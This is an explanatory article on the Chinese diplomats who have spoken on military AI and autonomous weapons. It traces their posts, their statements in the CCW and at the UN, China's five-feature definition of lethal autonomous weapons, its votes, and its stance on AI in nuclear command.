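# Leaders of China's Foreign Ministry Arms Control Department and their statements on AI

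## Who speaks for China on military AI?

The Department of Arms Control in China's Foreign Ministry drafts policy on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. Its director-general works in Beijing. China's Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs works in Geneva, where much of the UN's disarmament diplomacy takes place. The holders of these two posts have given most of China's speeches abroad on military AI, meaning any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. They also speak on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Fu Cong, Li Song, Sun Xiaobo and Shen Jian have made most of the recorded statements since the mid-2010s. Li Chijiang took over the Geneva post in August 2026.

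All five are civilians. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not the Foreign Ministry, so these diplomats state positions on weapons they don't develop or command.

### Beijing and Geneva

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the department responsible for international arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, and global and regional security. The department reports on these subjects, "organizes the development of relevant policies", organises treaty negotiations, works with other departments on compliance and guides China's missions abroad. Chik, in *China fills year-old EU envoy void by naming new ambassador*, a South China Morning Post article, wrote that the department "formulates policy", which suggests more control over policy than the ministry's wording does. The ministry's wording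 leaves room for other ministries and the military to formulate much of the policy.

AI does not appear in the description, but it does appear in the department's documents. *The Department of Arms Control*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists among them the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's general proposal of October 2023 on how the world should govern AI. The later list in the ministry's *Statements and Documents* includes an August 2026 speech that Sun Xiaobo gave under a second title, coordinator for AI affairs.

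The director-general runs the office that coordinates arms control policy and guides China's missions abroad. The disarmament ambassador works at the Geneva mission, which takes guidance from that office. His full title is Deputy Permanent Representative to the UN Office at Geneva and Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs, so he is also a deputy to the head of the mission. Because he is based in Geneva, he can follow a negotiation through the year, while the director-general flies in for major meetings.

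English-language sources blur the two jobs. The South China Morning Post called Li Song China's "arms control ambassador to the United Nations", which readers could easily mistake for the separate post of UN ambassador in New York. Directors-general also use "Ambassador" as a personal title, so the title alone doesn't show which office someone holds. For example, the ministry headed one First Committee speech "Statement by Ambassador FU Cong, Director-General", although Fu had already left Geneva.

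### The forums

Military AI comes up in several places, and which official speaks depends a good deal on the place.

The Conference on Disarmament is a standing body of 65 states in Geneva. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025), the delegation called it the "single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum" but conceded that its five subsidiary bodies had failed to agree on substantive reports that year. China's ambassador handles the conference's ordinary sessions. For example, on 11 August 2026 Li Chijiang answered a joint statement by the United States and others about a Chinese missile test, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

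The conference holds a high-level segment each year for visitors from capitals, where the director-general may speak. Sun Xiaobo spoke for China in February 2024 (Sun, 2024, *Remarks by Director-General Mr. SUN Xiaobo at the High-Level Segment*) and again the next year (Sun, 2025, *Remarks by Director-General Mr. Sun Xiaobo at the High-level Segment*). In February 2026 the ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke instead and warned about security risks in "emerging fields" (Shen, 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*).

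The dedicated forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate agreements called protocols. China's ambassador in Geneva handles these talks. The treaty's members held their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The third, in April 2016, drew 94 states, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss possible rules, replaced the informal meetings. The group sits below the yearly meetings of the parties and a review conference held every five years. At the December 2021 review conference, Li Song submitted China's first position paper on regulating military applications of AI as a whole, as Zhao (2021) reported for China Daily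 in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*.

In New York, military AI is handled by the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which meets each October. The committee holds a general debate, then thematic debates on one subject at a time. The director-general usually leads China's delegation and speaks in the general debate. Wang (2016, *Statement by Ambassador WANG Qun, Director-General of the Arms Control Department*) and Fu (2019, *Statement by Ambassador FU Cong, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*) both did so. Sun did the same in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

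The ambassador then speaks in the thematic debates. Shen Jian addressed cyber, digital and AI technologies in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (2025). A year later, Li Chijiang spoke in the debate on nuclear weapons, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). This division of labour is only a habit. In 2022, Fu Cong's last year as director-general, Ambassador Li Song headed the First Committee delegation, according to the Foreign Ministry's list of speeches.

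On 15 June 2026 Shen Jian set out China's position at the UN's informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, another venue the General Assembly has recently added. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) covers his appearance.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, are held outside the UN. Governments do not negotiate a treaty at them, and each can choose whether to endorse the closing text. China appears to have sent deputy directors-general to lead its delegations, Ma Shengkun in 2024 and Li Chijiang in 2026. The Foreign Ministry listed both men as Sun's deputies in April 2024. By May 2026, Li and Wang Daxue held those posts, and after Li moved to Geneva only Wang remained.

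### How one state can stop the CCW

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, without a vote. The chair reads out a proposal and asks whether anyone objects. In a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, the chair asks, "May I take it that the Preparatory Committee wishes to proceed accordingly?" and, when nobody objects, declares, "It is so decided." A proposal can pass even if some delegations don't support it, as long as none of them objects. A single objection is enough to stop it.

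Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the review conference on 16 November 2026, before governments could settle the question they had met to decide. Five days later, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), 128 parties agreed to begin work on an international instrument on autonomous weapons and to finish within two years. The parties reached consensus by keeping the terms vague. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

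The CCW's consensus rule affects how to interpret China's record in two ways. First, a state need not voice an objection that another state has already raised, so China's silence on a given day is weak evidence of what it would have accepted. Second, China has long preferred to make arms control law by consensus. When the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in April 2013, China abstained. The *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, in its *Correspondents' Reports* (2013), reports the Chinese delegate's explanation that Beijing wanted a treaty reached by consensus and objected to "pushing through" an arms control agreement in the Assembly. China's objection was largely about procedure, since another Chinese delegate said that October that China had "no substantive difficulties with the content of the treaty", and China joined it in 2020. A majority can pass a resolution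 over China's objection in the General Assembly but not in the CCW, and this difference is relevant when Chinese diplomats praise the CCW as the proper place to discuss autonomous weapons.

### The office-holders

Wu Haitao is the first Chinese disarmament ambassador on record as speaking about lethal autonomous weapons. According to the *Correspondents' Reports*, he noted "growing international concern" about lethal "autonomous robots" at the meeting of CCW parties on 14 November 2013. He called China "open to relevant discussions under the CCW framework" and asked for study of definitions and scope. He had held the post since at least October 2012, the date of *Statement by H.E. Mr. WU Haitao, Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs of China* (Wu 2012).

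Fu Cong came next, and he had served in Geneva before he became director-general. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, he was deputy permanent representative there from 2014 to 2018, "focusing primarily on disarmament affairs", and headed the department from 2018 to 2022. Beijing Review's *China Calls for Safeguarding Post-War International Arms Control Regime* (2015) called him "newly appointed" as disarmament ambassador in March 2015, so he probably arrived late in 2014 or took up the disarmament title a little after the move. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) confirmed that he had held the title when it named Li Song in February 2019 as ambassador for disarmament affairs "replacing Fu Cong".

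Fu's predecessor in Beijing, Wang Qun, had also held both posts. The UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of China presents credentials* (2018) lists him as disarmament ambassador from 2007 to 2011 and director-general from 2014 to 2018.

The date Sun Xiaobo became director-general is harder to establish. He held the post by 11 April 2023, when he met a Dutch counterpart for the talks described in *China and the Netherlands Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The ministry still listed him in the post on 25 November 2026.

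China Daily reported Shen Jian's appointment to replace Li Song in October 2023. UNITAR's *Ambassador SHEN Jian* records that Shen had been a deputy director-general in Beijing. Li Chijiang held the same rank before he went to Geneva. The formal notice of Li Chijiang's appointment, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Appoints New Ambassadors* (2026), is dated 28 August 2026, more than two weeks after he had spoken at the Conference on Disarmament as ambassador. Such notices can evidently come later than the actual change, so the months in the table are accurate only to within a few weeks.

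| Official | Post | In post | Main forum for AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Haitao | Disarmament ambassador | By October 2012 to at least December 2013 | CCW |
| Wang Qun | Director-general | 2014–2018 | First Committee |
| Fu Cong | Disarmament ambassador | 2014–2018 | CCW |
| Fu Cong | Director-general | 2018–2022 | First Committee |
| Li Song | Disarmament ambassador | February 2019–2023 | CCW |
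| Sun Xiaobo | Director-general | By April 2023 to the present | First Committee |
| Shen Jian | Disarmament ambassador | October 2023–August 2026 | CCW and First Committee thematic debates |
| Li Chijiang | Disarmament ambassador | Since August 2026 | CCW; earlier REAIM, as deputy director-general |

### Set speeches

Almost everything these men say in public about weapons comes from prepared texts that rely heavily on stock phrases. In 2012 Wu told the chairman of the First Committee that "rich diplomatic experience and wisdom" would guide the session to success. In 2016 Wang told a different chairman the same thing in nearly the same words. By 2019 Fu had replaced "wisdom" with "outstanding talent".

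The substance of the statements also repeats. Wu said in 2013 that China "attaches importance to and supports all the work under the CCW". In its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, China wrote that it "attaches great importance to and actively supports all work" there. China submits such papers under the country's name, including the one in AGORA's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). That paper dates from Fu's years in Geneva but names no speaker, so it is safer to treat it as China's position than as Fu's.

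In the October 2024 statement on conventional weapons published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons and said that it "advocates that it is necessary to negotiate". In the ministry's October 2025 text, China kept the phrase about the forum but, on negotiation, said that it "supports" a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The change from "advocates" to "supports" could reflect a cooler attitude or a translator's choice, since these are English versions of Chinese originals. One such edit proves little, but it is much better evidence that policy has changed if it persists in the next year's speeches and working papers, whoever delivers them.

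The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, examines a 2022 Chinese working paper that used five traits to define which weapons should be prohibited. A weapon must have all five traits to be prohibited, so the definition covers far fewer weapons than it would if any one trait were enough.

The speakers sometimes depart from their prepared texts. Fu opened his 2019 First Committee speech with "a brief response" to an earlier remark before turning to his main statement, and in August 2026 Li Chijiang delivered a rebuttal on missile tests at the same meeting as the criticism it answered. These replies reveal more about the individual diplomat than prepared speeches do, but they are rare on AI.

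## What have they said about autonomous weapons?

China first backed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2016 and still supported one in October 2025. In 2018 it limited its support to a ban on using the weapons. It also defined them so narrowly that critics doubt the ban would affect any army.

### From a protocol to a ban on use, 2016–2018

At the December 2016 CCW review conference, while Fu Cong was disarmament ambassador, China submitted a position paper supporting a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The paper's model was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits states that join it from using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not from developing or making them.

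China made the same distinction openly on 13 April 2018, the last day of an expert group session. Its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. It isn't safe to attribute the announcement to Fu, because he moved from Geneva to Beijing that year and the usual accounts credit the delegation. On the same day, China's air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, according to a Lawfare article that month by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military. The contest was consistent with the proposal, since the ban would not have covered development.

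One practical argument for banning only use is that much of the relevant software has civilian uses, and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden research from ordinary research. In a working paper for the same session, China also warned against prejudging the talks in ways that might hold back AI.

The weakness of such a ban is that states can keep the weapons ready to use if they decide to break it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but several major powers kept stockpiling them for decades. Governments did not agree to end development and production until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

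### The five-part definition

China's working paper of April 2018 also defines a lethal autonomous weapon by five basic features. The table compares these with a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one picks its own target, its software recognises only radar vehicles, and an operator can call it back by radio.

| Feature | What China means by it | Does the loitering munition have it? |
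|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or some other means, to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since the operator can step in |
| No way to terminate | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for one kind of target |
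| Self-evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

A weapon must have all five features to meet the definition. Only one of them clearly applies to the munition, so it falls outside, even though no human chooses what it destroys. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so the munition would qualify.

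Even without the radio link, the munition would not meet China's definition. It would then be fully autonomous and impossible to stop, but it would still attack only radar vehicles and learn nothing. An army could build and use thousands of them without violating the proposed ban.

Critics mainly object that the ban would cover almost nothing a state would want to build. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they can't call off and that changes its behaviour in ways they didn't expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon with the fourth feature would be unlawful even without a new protocol. The Lieber Institute's analysis criticised the ban's narrowness, and Kania called China's approach "strategic ambiguity" because it let Beijing appear to support a ban while its military kept its options open. The critics are right about the text of the definition,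 because China wrote that the features should include "but not be limited to" the five, which leaves room to add conditions and narrow the ban further.

China argues that states should agree on what they are regulating before they negotiate rules for it. Delegations have come to Geneva with very different weapons in mind. Under a broad definition, a ban could cover ship-defence guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Navies have used these guns for decades and won't give them up. The states that own the most advanced weapons are more likely to agree to a narrow definition, and a CCW protocol needs their agreement. This is a reasonable argument for settling definitions early, but it doesn't explain why the definition should require a weapon to have all five features.

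### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems

In 2022, while Li Song was ambassador, China submitted another working paper to the expert group. (Li had presented a broader paper on military AI in December 2021.) China kept the five features but now used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit. It added a category of "acceptable" weapons, which can have a high degree of autonomy provided that they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

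The change matters because the 2018 definition included no rules for weapons that fell outside it, while the 2022 scheme would set conditions for the recallable munition. The scheme also resembles the "two-tier approach" that the UN Secretary-General and many governments favour, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The resemblance is mostly structural. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, proposed in 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and all those that target people. Either criterion would be enough on its own, so an anti-personnel drone could be prohibited under the second while having only one or two of China's five features.

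China's categories also leave out the munition without a radio link. It isn't "unacceptable", because it discriminates between targets and doesn't learn, but it isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons that worry other governments are of this kind, and wartime jamming gives armies a reason to build drones that work without a link. China could cover these weapons by prohibiting whatever fails the "acceptable" test, which would make its position one of the stricter ones, but the 2022 paper doesn't commit it to doing so.

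### Shen Jian's years in Geneva

Shen Jian became ambassador in October 2023, shortly before the CCW's members gave the expert group a new mandate. They asked it to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its legal nature, and to finish by the end of 2026. China did not block the mandate. Shen was ambassador for almost all of the group's work from 2024 onwards.

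China's yearly statements in New York set out its position, though the published texts do not name the speaker. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), the delegation said the relevant weapons "should remain under human control". It wanted a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" and hoped for agreement on definition, characterisation and scope "as soon as possible". It also spoke of balancing military and security needs against humanitarian concerns.

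A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) more explicitly put consensus on "working characterisations" and scope before any negotiation. The delegation no longer expressed hope for quick progress and dropped the sentence on human control, although it still wanted military AI to be "controllable". It now urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. Although only an appeal, this goes further than the 2018 proposal, which did not cover development.

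Other governments were ready to move faster. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were prepared to negotiate on the basis of its draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The drawback of China's condition for these states is that any state that doesn't want a treaty can keep the definition unsettled alone, because the group works by consensus.

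The condition became harder to rely on in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which reported the agreement, described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Li Chijiang had replaced Shen by then.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. China has abstained in the recorded votes.

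| Date | Body | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156–5–8 | Probably abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164–6–7 | Probably abstained |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163–5–9 | Did not vote against |

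Russia has been much more hostile. In 2023 its delegate said Russia would vote against the whole draft and, separately, against four of its paragraphs, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

China abstained in 2024, as did India, Israel, Iran, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, according to the country list in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). These governments are very unlikely to have shared one motive. The United States, Britain and France voted in favour and Russia voted against, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to abstain.

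In its statement to the same committee that October, China called the CCW the right forum. The 2024 resolution set up consultations outside the CCW, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. China may have abstained on that resolution because it wanted to keep the subject in Geneva.

An objection to the forum would explain less about 2025. That year's resolution ordered no further consultations, as Stop Killer Robots complained. Its main request was that the CCW's members complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", which is close to what China says it wants. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the plenary total. If China did abstain again, it was probably objecting to more than the forum. For instance, the sponsors had included a reference to the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations to begin, while China was still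 asking for agreement on definitions first.

The 2026 draft more bluntly called for the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, identified the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By October 2026, the United States had switched from supporting these resolutions to opposing them, and China had still not joined the opponents.

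### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the question, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

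Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan at the start of the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which usually mean that delegations disagree about the wording. One proposed alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the expired mandate, so it would have left the expert group roughly where it had been since 2023. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

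Supporters of a treaty then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, they had a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer committed them to a binding instrument. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

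The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the resulting two-year mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners considered the two years lost.

Most of the visible resistance came from Russia, which repeatedly took the floor on the Friday with objections and small amendments, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The article named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and reported that some 100 states supported such rules. The United States had made clear before the conference that it preferred voluntary guidelines.

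Neither these reports nor Løvold's account lists China among the states that delayed the text. That fits its votes in New York, where it also didn't join the opponents, but it doesn't establish that China would have accepted Schialer's protocol. Because Russia refused even the word "negotiate", China never had to choose publicly between a treaty and its own conditions. The final wording suits those conditions well because it keeps the talks in the CCW and postpones the question of binding rules. Any instrument will also need consensus, so China can still block a definition broader than its own.

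## What have they said about other military uses of AI?

Most military AI is used outside autonomous weapons, for tasks such as sorting intelligence, suggesting targets, scheduling repairs and watching for missile launches. Chinese diplomats proposed principles for such uses in December 2021 and have mostly repeated them since. They haven't named a use that states should give up, and they have said very little about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

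### Li Song's two papers

Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song called China's position paper on military AI the first of its kind under the CCW when he presented it on 13 December 2021. He said it covered research, development and deployment as well as use, so it was broader than the 2018 proposal on autonomous weapons.

In the paper, China asks states in general terms to obey humanitarian law, reduce collateral casualties, and keep people in control of weapon systems and accountable for them. It also asks them to manage military uses in tiers and avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. China wants limits on the spread of military AI and common rules that all countries help to write.

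Li told the conference that "China opposes the use of AI technologies to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He also opposed using AI to undermine other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security". Chinese officials use a phrase close to "absolute military superiority" to criticise the United States. In October 2026, for example, Sun Xiaobo accused Washington of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through its nuclear alliances.

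Li's line is nearly impossible to apply as a rule for states because it forbids a purpose. A government that buys ten thousand AI-guided drones can always say they are for self-defence, which the paper allows. The part about sovereignty also has a gap, because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and so would not consider an attack there a violation of another country's sovereignty.

The paper does not define human control, provide for inspections or set deadlines. But its passages on humanitarian law and human control are clear enough for other governments to quote back at Beijing, so The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) was too harsh in dismissing the paper as "gibberish". *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued that China wanted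 to present itself as a responsible international player. If so, the paper let China do that at little risk, because outsiders cannot check whether it follows its own advice.

Li submitted another paper, on the ethics of AI, to the yearly meeting of CCW members on 16 November 2022. He told them that countries needed to understand AI ethics better and that AI should be "safe, reliable, controllable", according to Xinhua (2022). Most of the paper isn't about weapons. China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) lists among its highlights the risk that misuse of AI could undermine human dignity and violate human rights. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* also covers privacy and opposes exclusionary practices between countries. The United States had restricted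 exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The CCW was an odd place to raise these subjects because it has no authority over civilian technology or trade.

### Fu Cong and the five nuclear powers

In early January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), whose officials meet in the P5 process, jointly pledged to prevent nuclear war. Straight after the pledge, Fu Cong, then director-general, told reporters in Beijing that he wanted the five to discuss more than nuclear weapons, "including outer space, missile defense, even AI and other emerging technologies", The Japan Times reported.

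Fu had made much the same proposal in November 2020 without naming AI. At an online conference hosted by the European Union, the chair pressed him on how open China was about its nuclear arsenal. Fu (2020), in *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference*, defended keeping warhead numbers secret and offered the wider agenda instead. That agenda would include US missile defence, which China has long complained about, and take some attention off China's own arsenal. Fu may also have meant it sincerely, since a country with few warheads has good reason to worry about any technology that could find or intercept them.

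In the prepared part of the same speech, Fu called for negotiations on AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology to produce "legally-binding international instruments or codes of conduct as soon as possible". This is more ambitious than anything Sun has since said about military AI as a whole, although codes of conduct would have been much weaker than a treaty. In his other published speeches and interviews as director-general, Fu said little about AI and far more about nuclear weapons, American withdrawals from treaties and export controls.

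There is little sign that the five powers took up his suggestion. China coordinated their meetings from August 2024 to August 2025. The summary of that year in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, covers nuclear policies and mutual trust but not AI.

### Sun Xiaobo's speeches, 2023–2025

Sun Xiaobo at first treated AI mainly as a general governance question. In *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo* (2023), he told the First Committee that China stood for "putting people in the center" and "AI for good". The only military use he mentioned was autonomous weapons. In February 2024 he told the Conference on Disarmament that AI's development had "surpassed all expectations" and that countries should acknowledge the security risks, but he said nothing specific about armed forces.

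Military AI became a separate topic in October 2024, when the First Committee was considering its first resolution on it. In *Statement by Mr. Sun Xiaobo*, Sun (2024) said that countries should develop and apply AI in the military field "in a prudent and responsible manner" and called for stronger regulation. At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2025, he asked countries, "especially" major ones, to take the same attitude towards research and development. He also suggested that the conference invite scientists and people from industry to brief it on new technology, which is one of the few practical proposals in his speeches.

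In October 2025, Sun (2025) said in *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo* that the UN "should be the main platform" for discussing military AI, and warned against "discriminatory and exclusive standards". He left the principles to Shen Jian, who set them out in a thematic debate later that month. Shen warned of "long-term impacts and potential risks" in "strategic security, rules on governance, and ethics", wording that comes from the opening of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021).

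### The four principles of October 2026

Sun gave his fullest account of military AI on 8 October 2026, again at the First Committee. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported four principles from it. The table compares them with China's April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

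| Sun's principle, October 2026 | Closest wording in April 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Weapon systems "must be under human control" | It was one point under a "people-centered approach" and is now a heading |
| Responsible use | "A prudent and responsible approach" | Very little |
| Differentiated regulation | "Tiered and categorized management" | It was one part of "agile governance" and now has its own name |
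| Inclusive consultation | "Multilateralism", with "broad participation and extensive consensus" | The label |

Sun said that "humans must remain the ultimate responsible actors" and that "relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control. He did not say which systems are relevant. A program that recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapons system, although it can greatly influence who gets killed.

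China says that responsible use means countries should avoid an AI arms race and should not seek "absolute military superiority", the phrase Li Song used in 2021. In the April 2025 submission, China added that countries may still strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities".

Differentiated regulation means stricter rules for riskier uses. For example, software that schedules lorry repairs might need only ordinary testing, while software that selects targets would need much more. In April 2025, China proposed that states build a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It did not say which uses belong at which level, and it left domestic rules to each country's "national conditions", so two armies could put the same targeting software in different classes and both claim to follow the principle.

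China wants inclusive consultation, in which all countries help write the rules, the UN plays a central role, and developing countries have more say. The government said in the white paper that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all countries accept. This is a fair objection to a group of rich states regulating everyone else. But a few unwilling powers could hold up any rule, as in the CCW.

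Sun's new list combined older ideas. From September 2024 to February 2026, Chinese officials used a fairly fixed set of five principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance, and multilateralism. According to Fudan University's summary, Shen listed four in June 2026: peace and justice, prudence and responsibility, humanitarian principles, and multilateral consultations. Neither Shen's list nor Sun's includes "AI for good" or "agile governance".

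In October Sun advocated military AI that is "peaceful and just, reliable and controllable", according to a Chinese-language report by China News Service (2026). "Reliable" and "controllable" go back years. The main addition was "peaceful and just", and "just" is new in this setting. The government had already used "peace and justice" in the white paper for arms control in general, alongside developing countries' wish for a fairer system, so "just" probably refers more to fairness between states than to the ethics of particular weapons.

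None of this asks armies to stop adopting AI. Shen called its military use an "irreversible trend" in the same June speech.

### AI in nuclear command

Sun did not mention AI in nuclear command in any of his five published speeches from October 2023 to October 2025, although he discussed nuclear weapons at length in all of them. China's clearest statement on the subject came from Xi Jinping. In November 2024, he and President Joe Biden agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control, according to RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore.

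Their understanding covers the decision, but nuclear command also includes functions such as early warning, planning and communications. If an AI system misread satellite data as an incoming attack and recommended a response, a leader with ten minutes to decide might accept the advice. This would not break the understanding, because a human would have made the decision. RSIS warns that people under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

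China has been less willing to accept wider wording. In September 2024, two months before Xi met Biden, it declined to endorse a summit text that pledged human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media (2024) reported. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. The vote was 118 to 9, with China among the 44 abstentions.

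The other four recognised nuclear powers voted against. Russia considered the discussion premature in the General Assembly, while Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to theirs but does not say which of these objections China shared.

The resolution also urged nuclear powers to publish policies that affirm human control. China had released its white paper four days earlier. In the section on nuclear policy, the government describes command as "highly centralized" and says that units follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. It also says that China is improving its early warning, command and control, and ability to respond quickly. The section does not mention AI, even though AI would be most useful and most dangerous in these functions.

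China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is one reason its leaders need AI less. A government that will fire only after an attack can wait for better information. That advantage shrinks as China works on responding faster.

The officials have not publicly expanded on the Xi–Biden principle, but outsiders have tried to. *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026) describes one attempt, from September 2026.

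### The REAIM summits

China endorsed the closing text of the first REAIM summit and declined the next two. None of the texts was legally binding.

| Summit | Closing text | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Declined | Endorsed |
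| A Coruña, February 2026 | Joint declaration | 35 of 85 present | Declined | Declined |

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the delegation in The Hague. He cited Li Song's two papers, according to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reported that he also told the summit to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the UN. China gave up little by endorsing the text. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, complained that states could still develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

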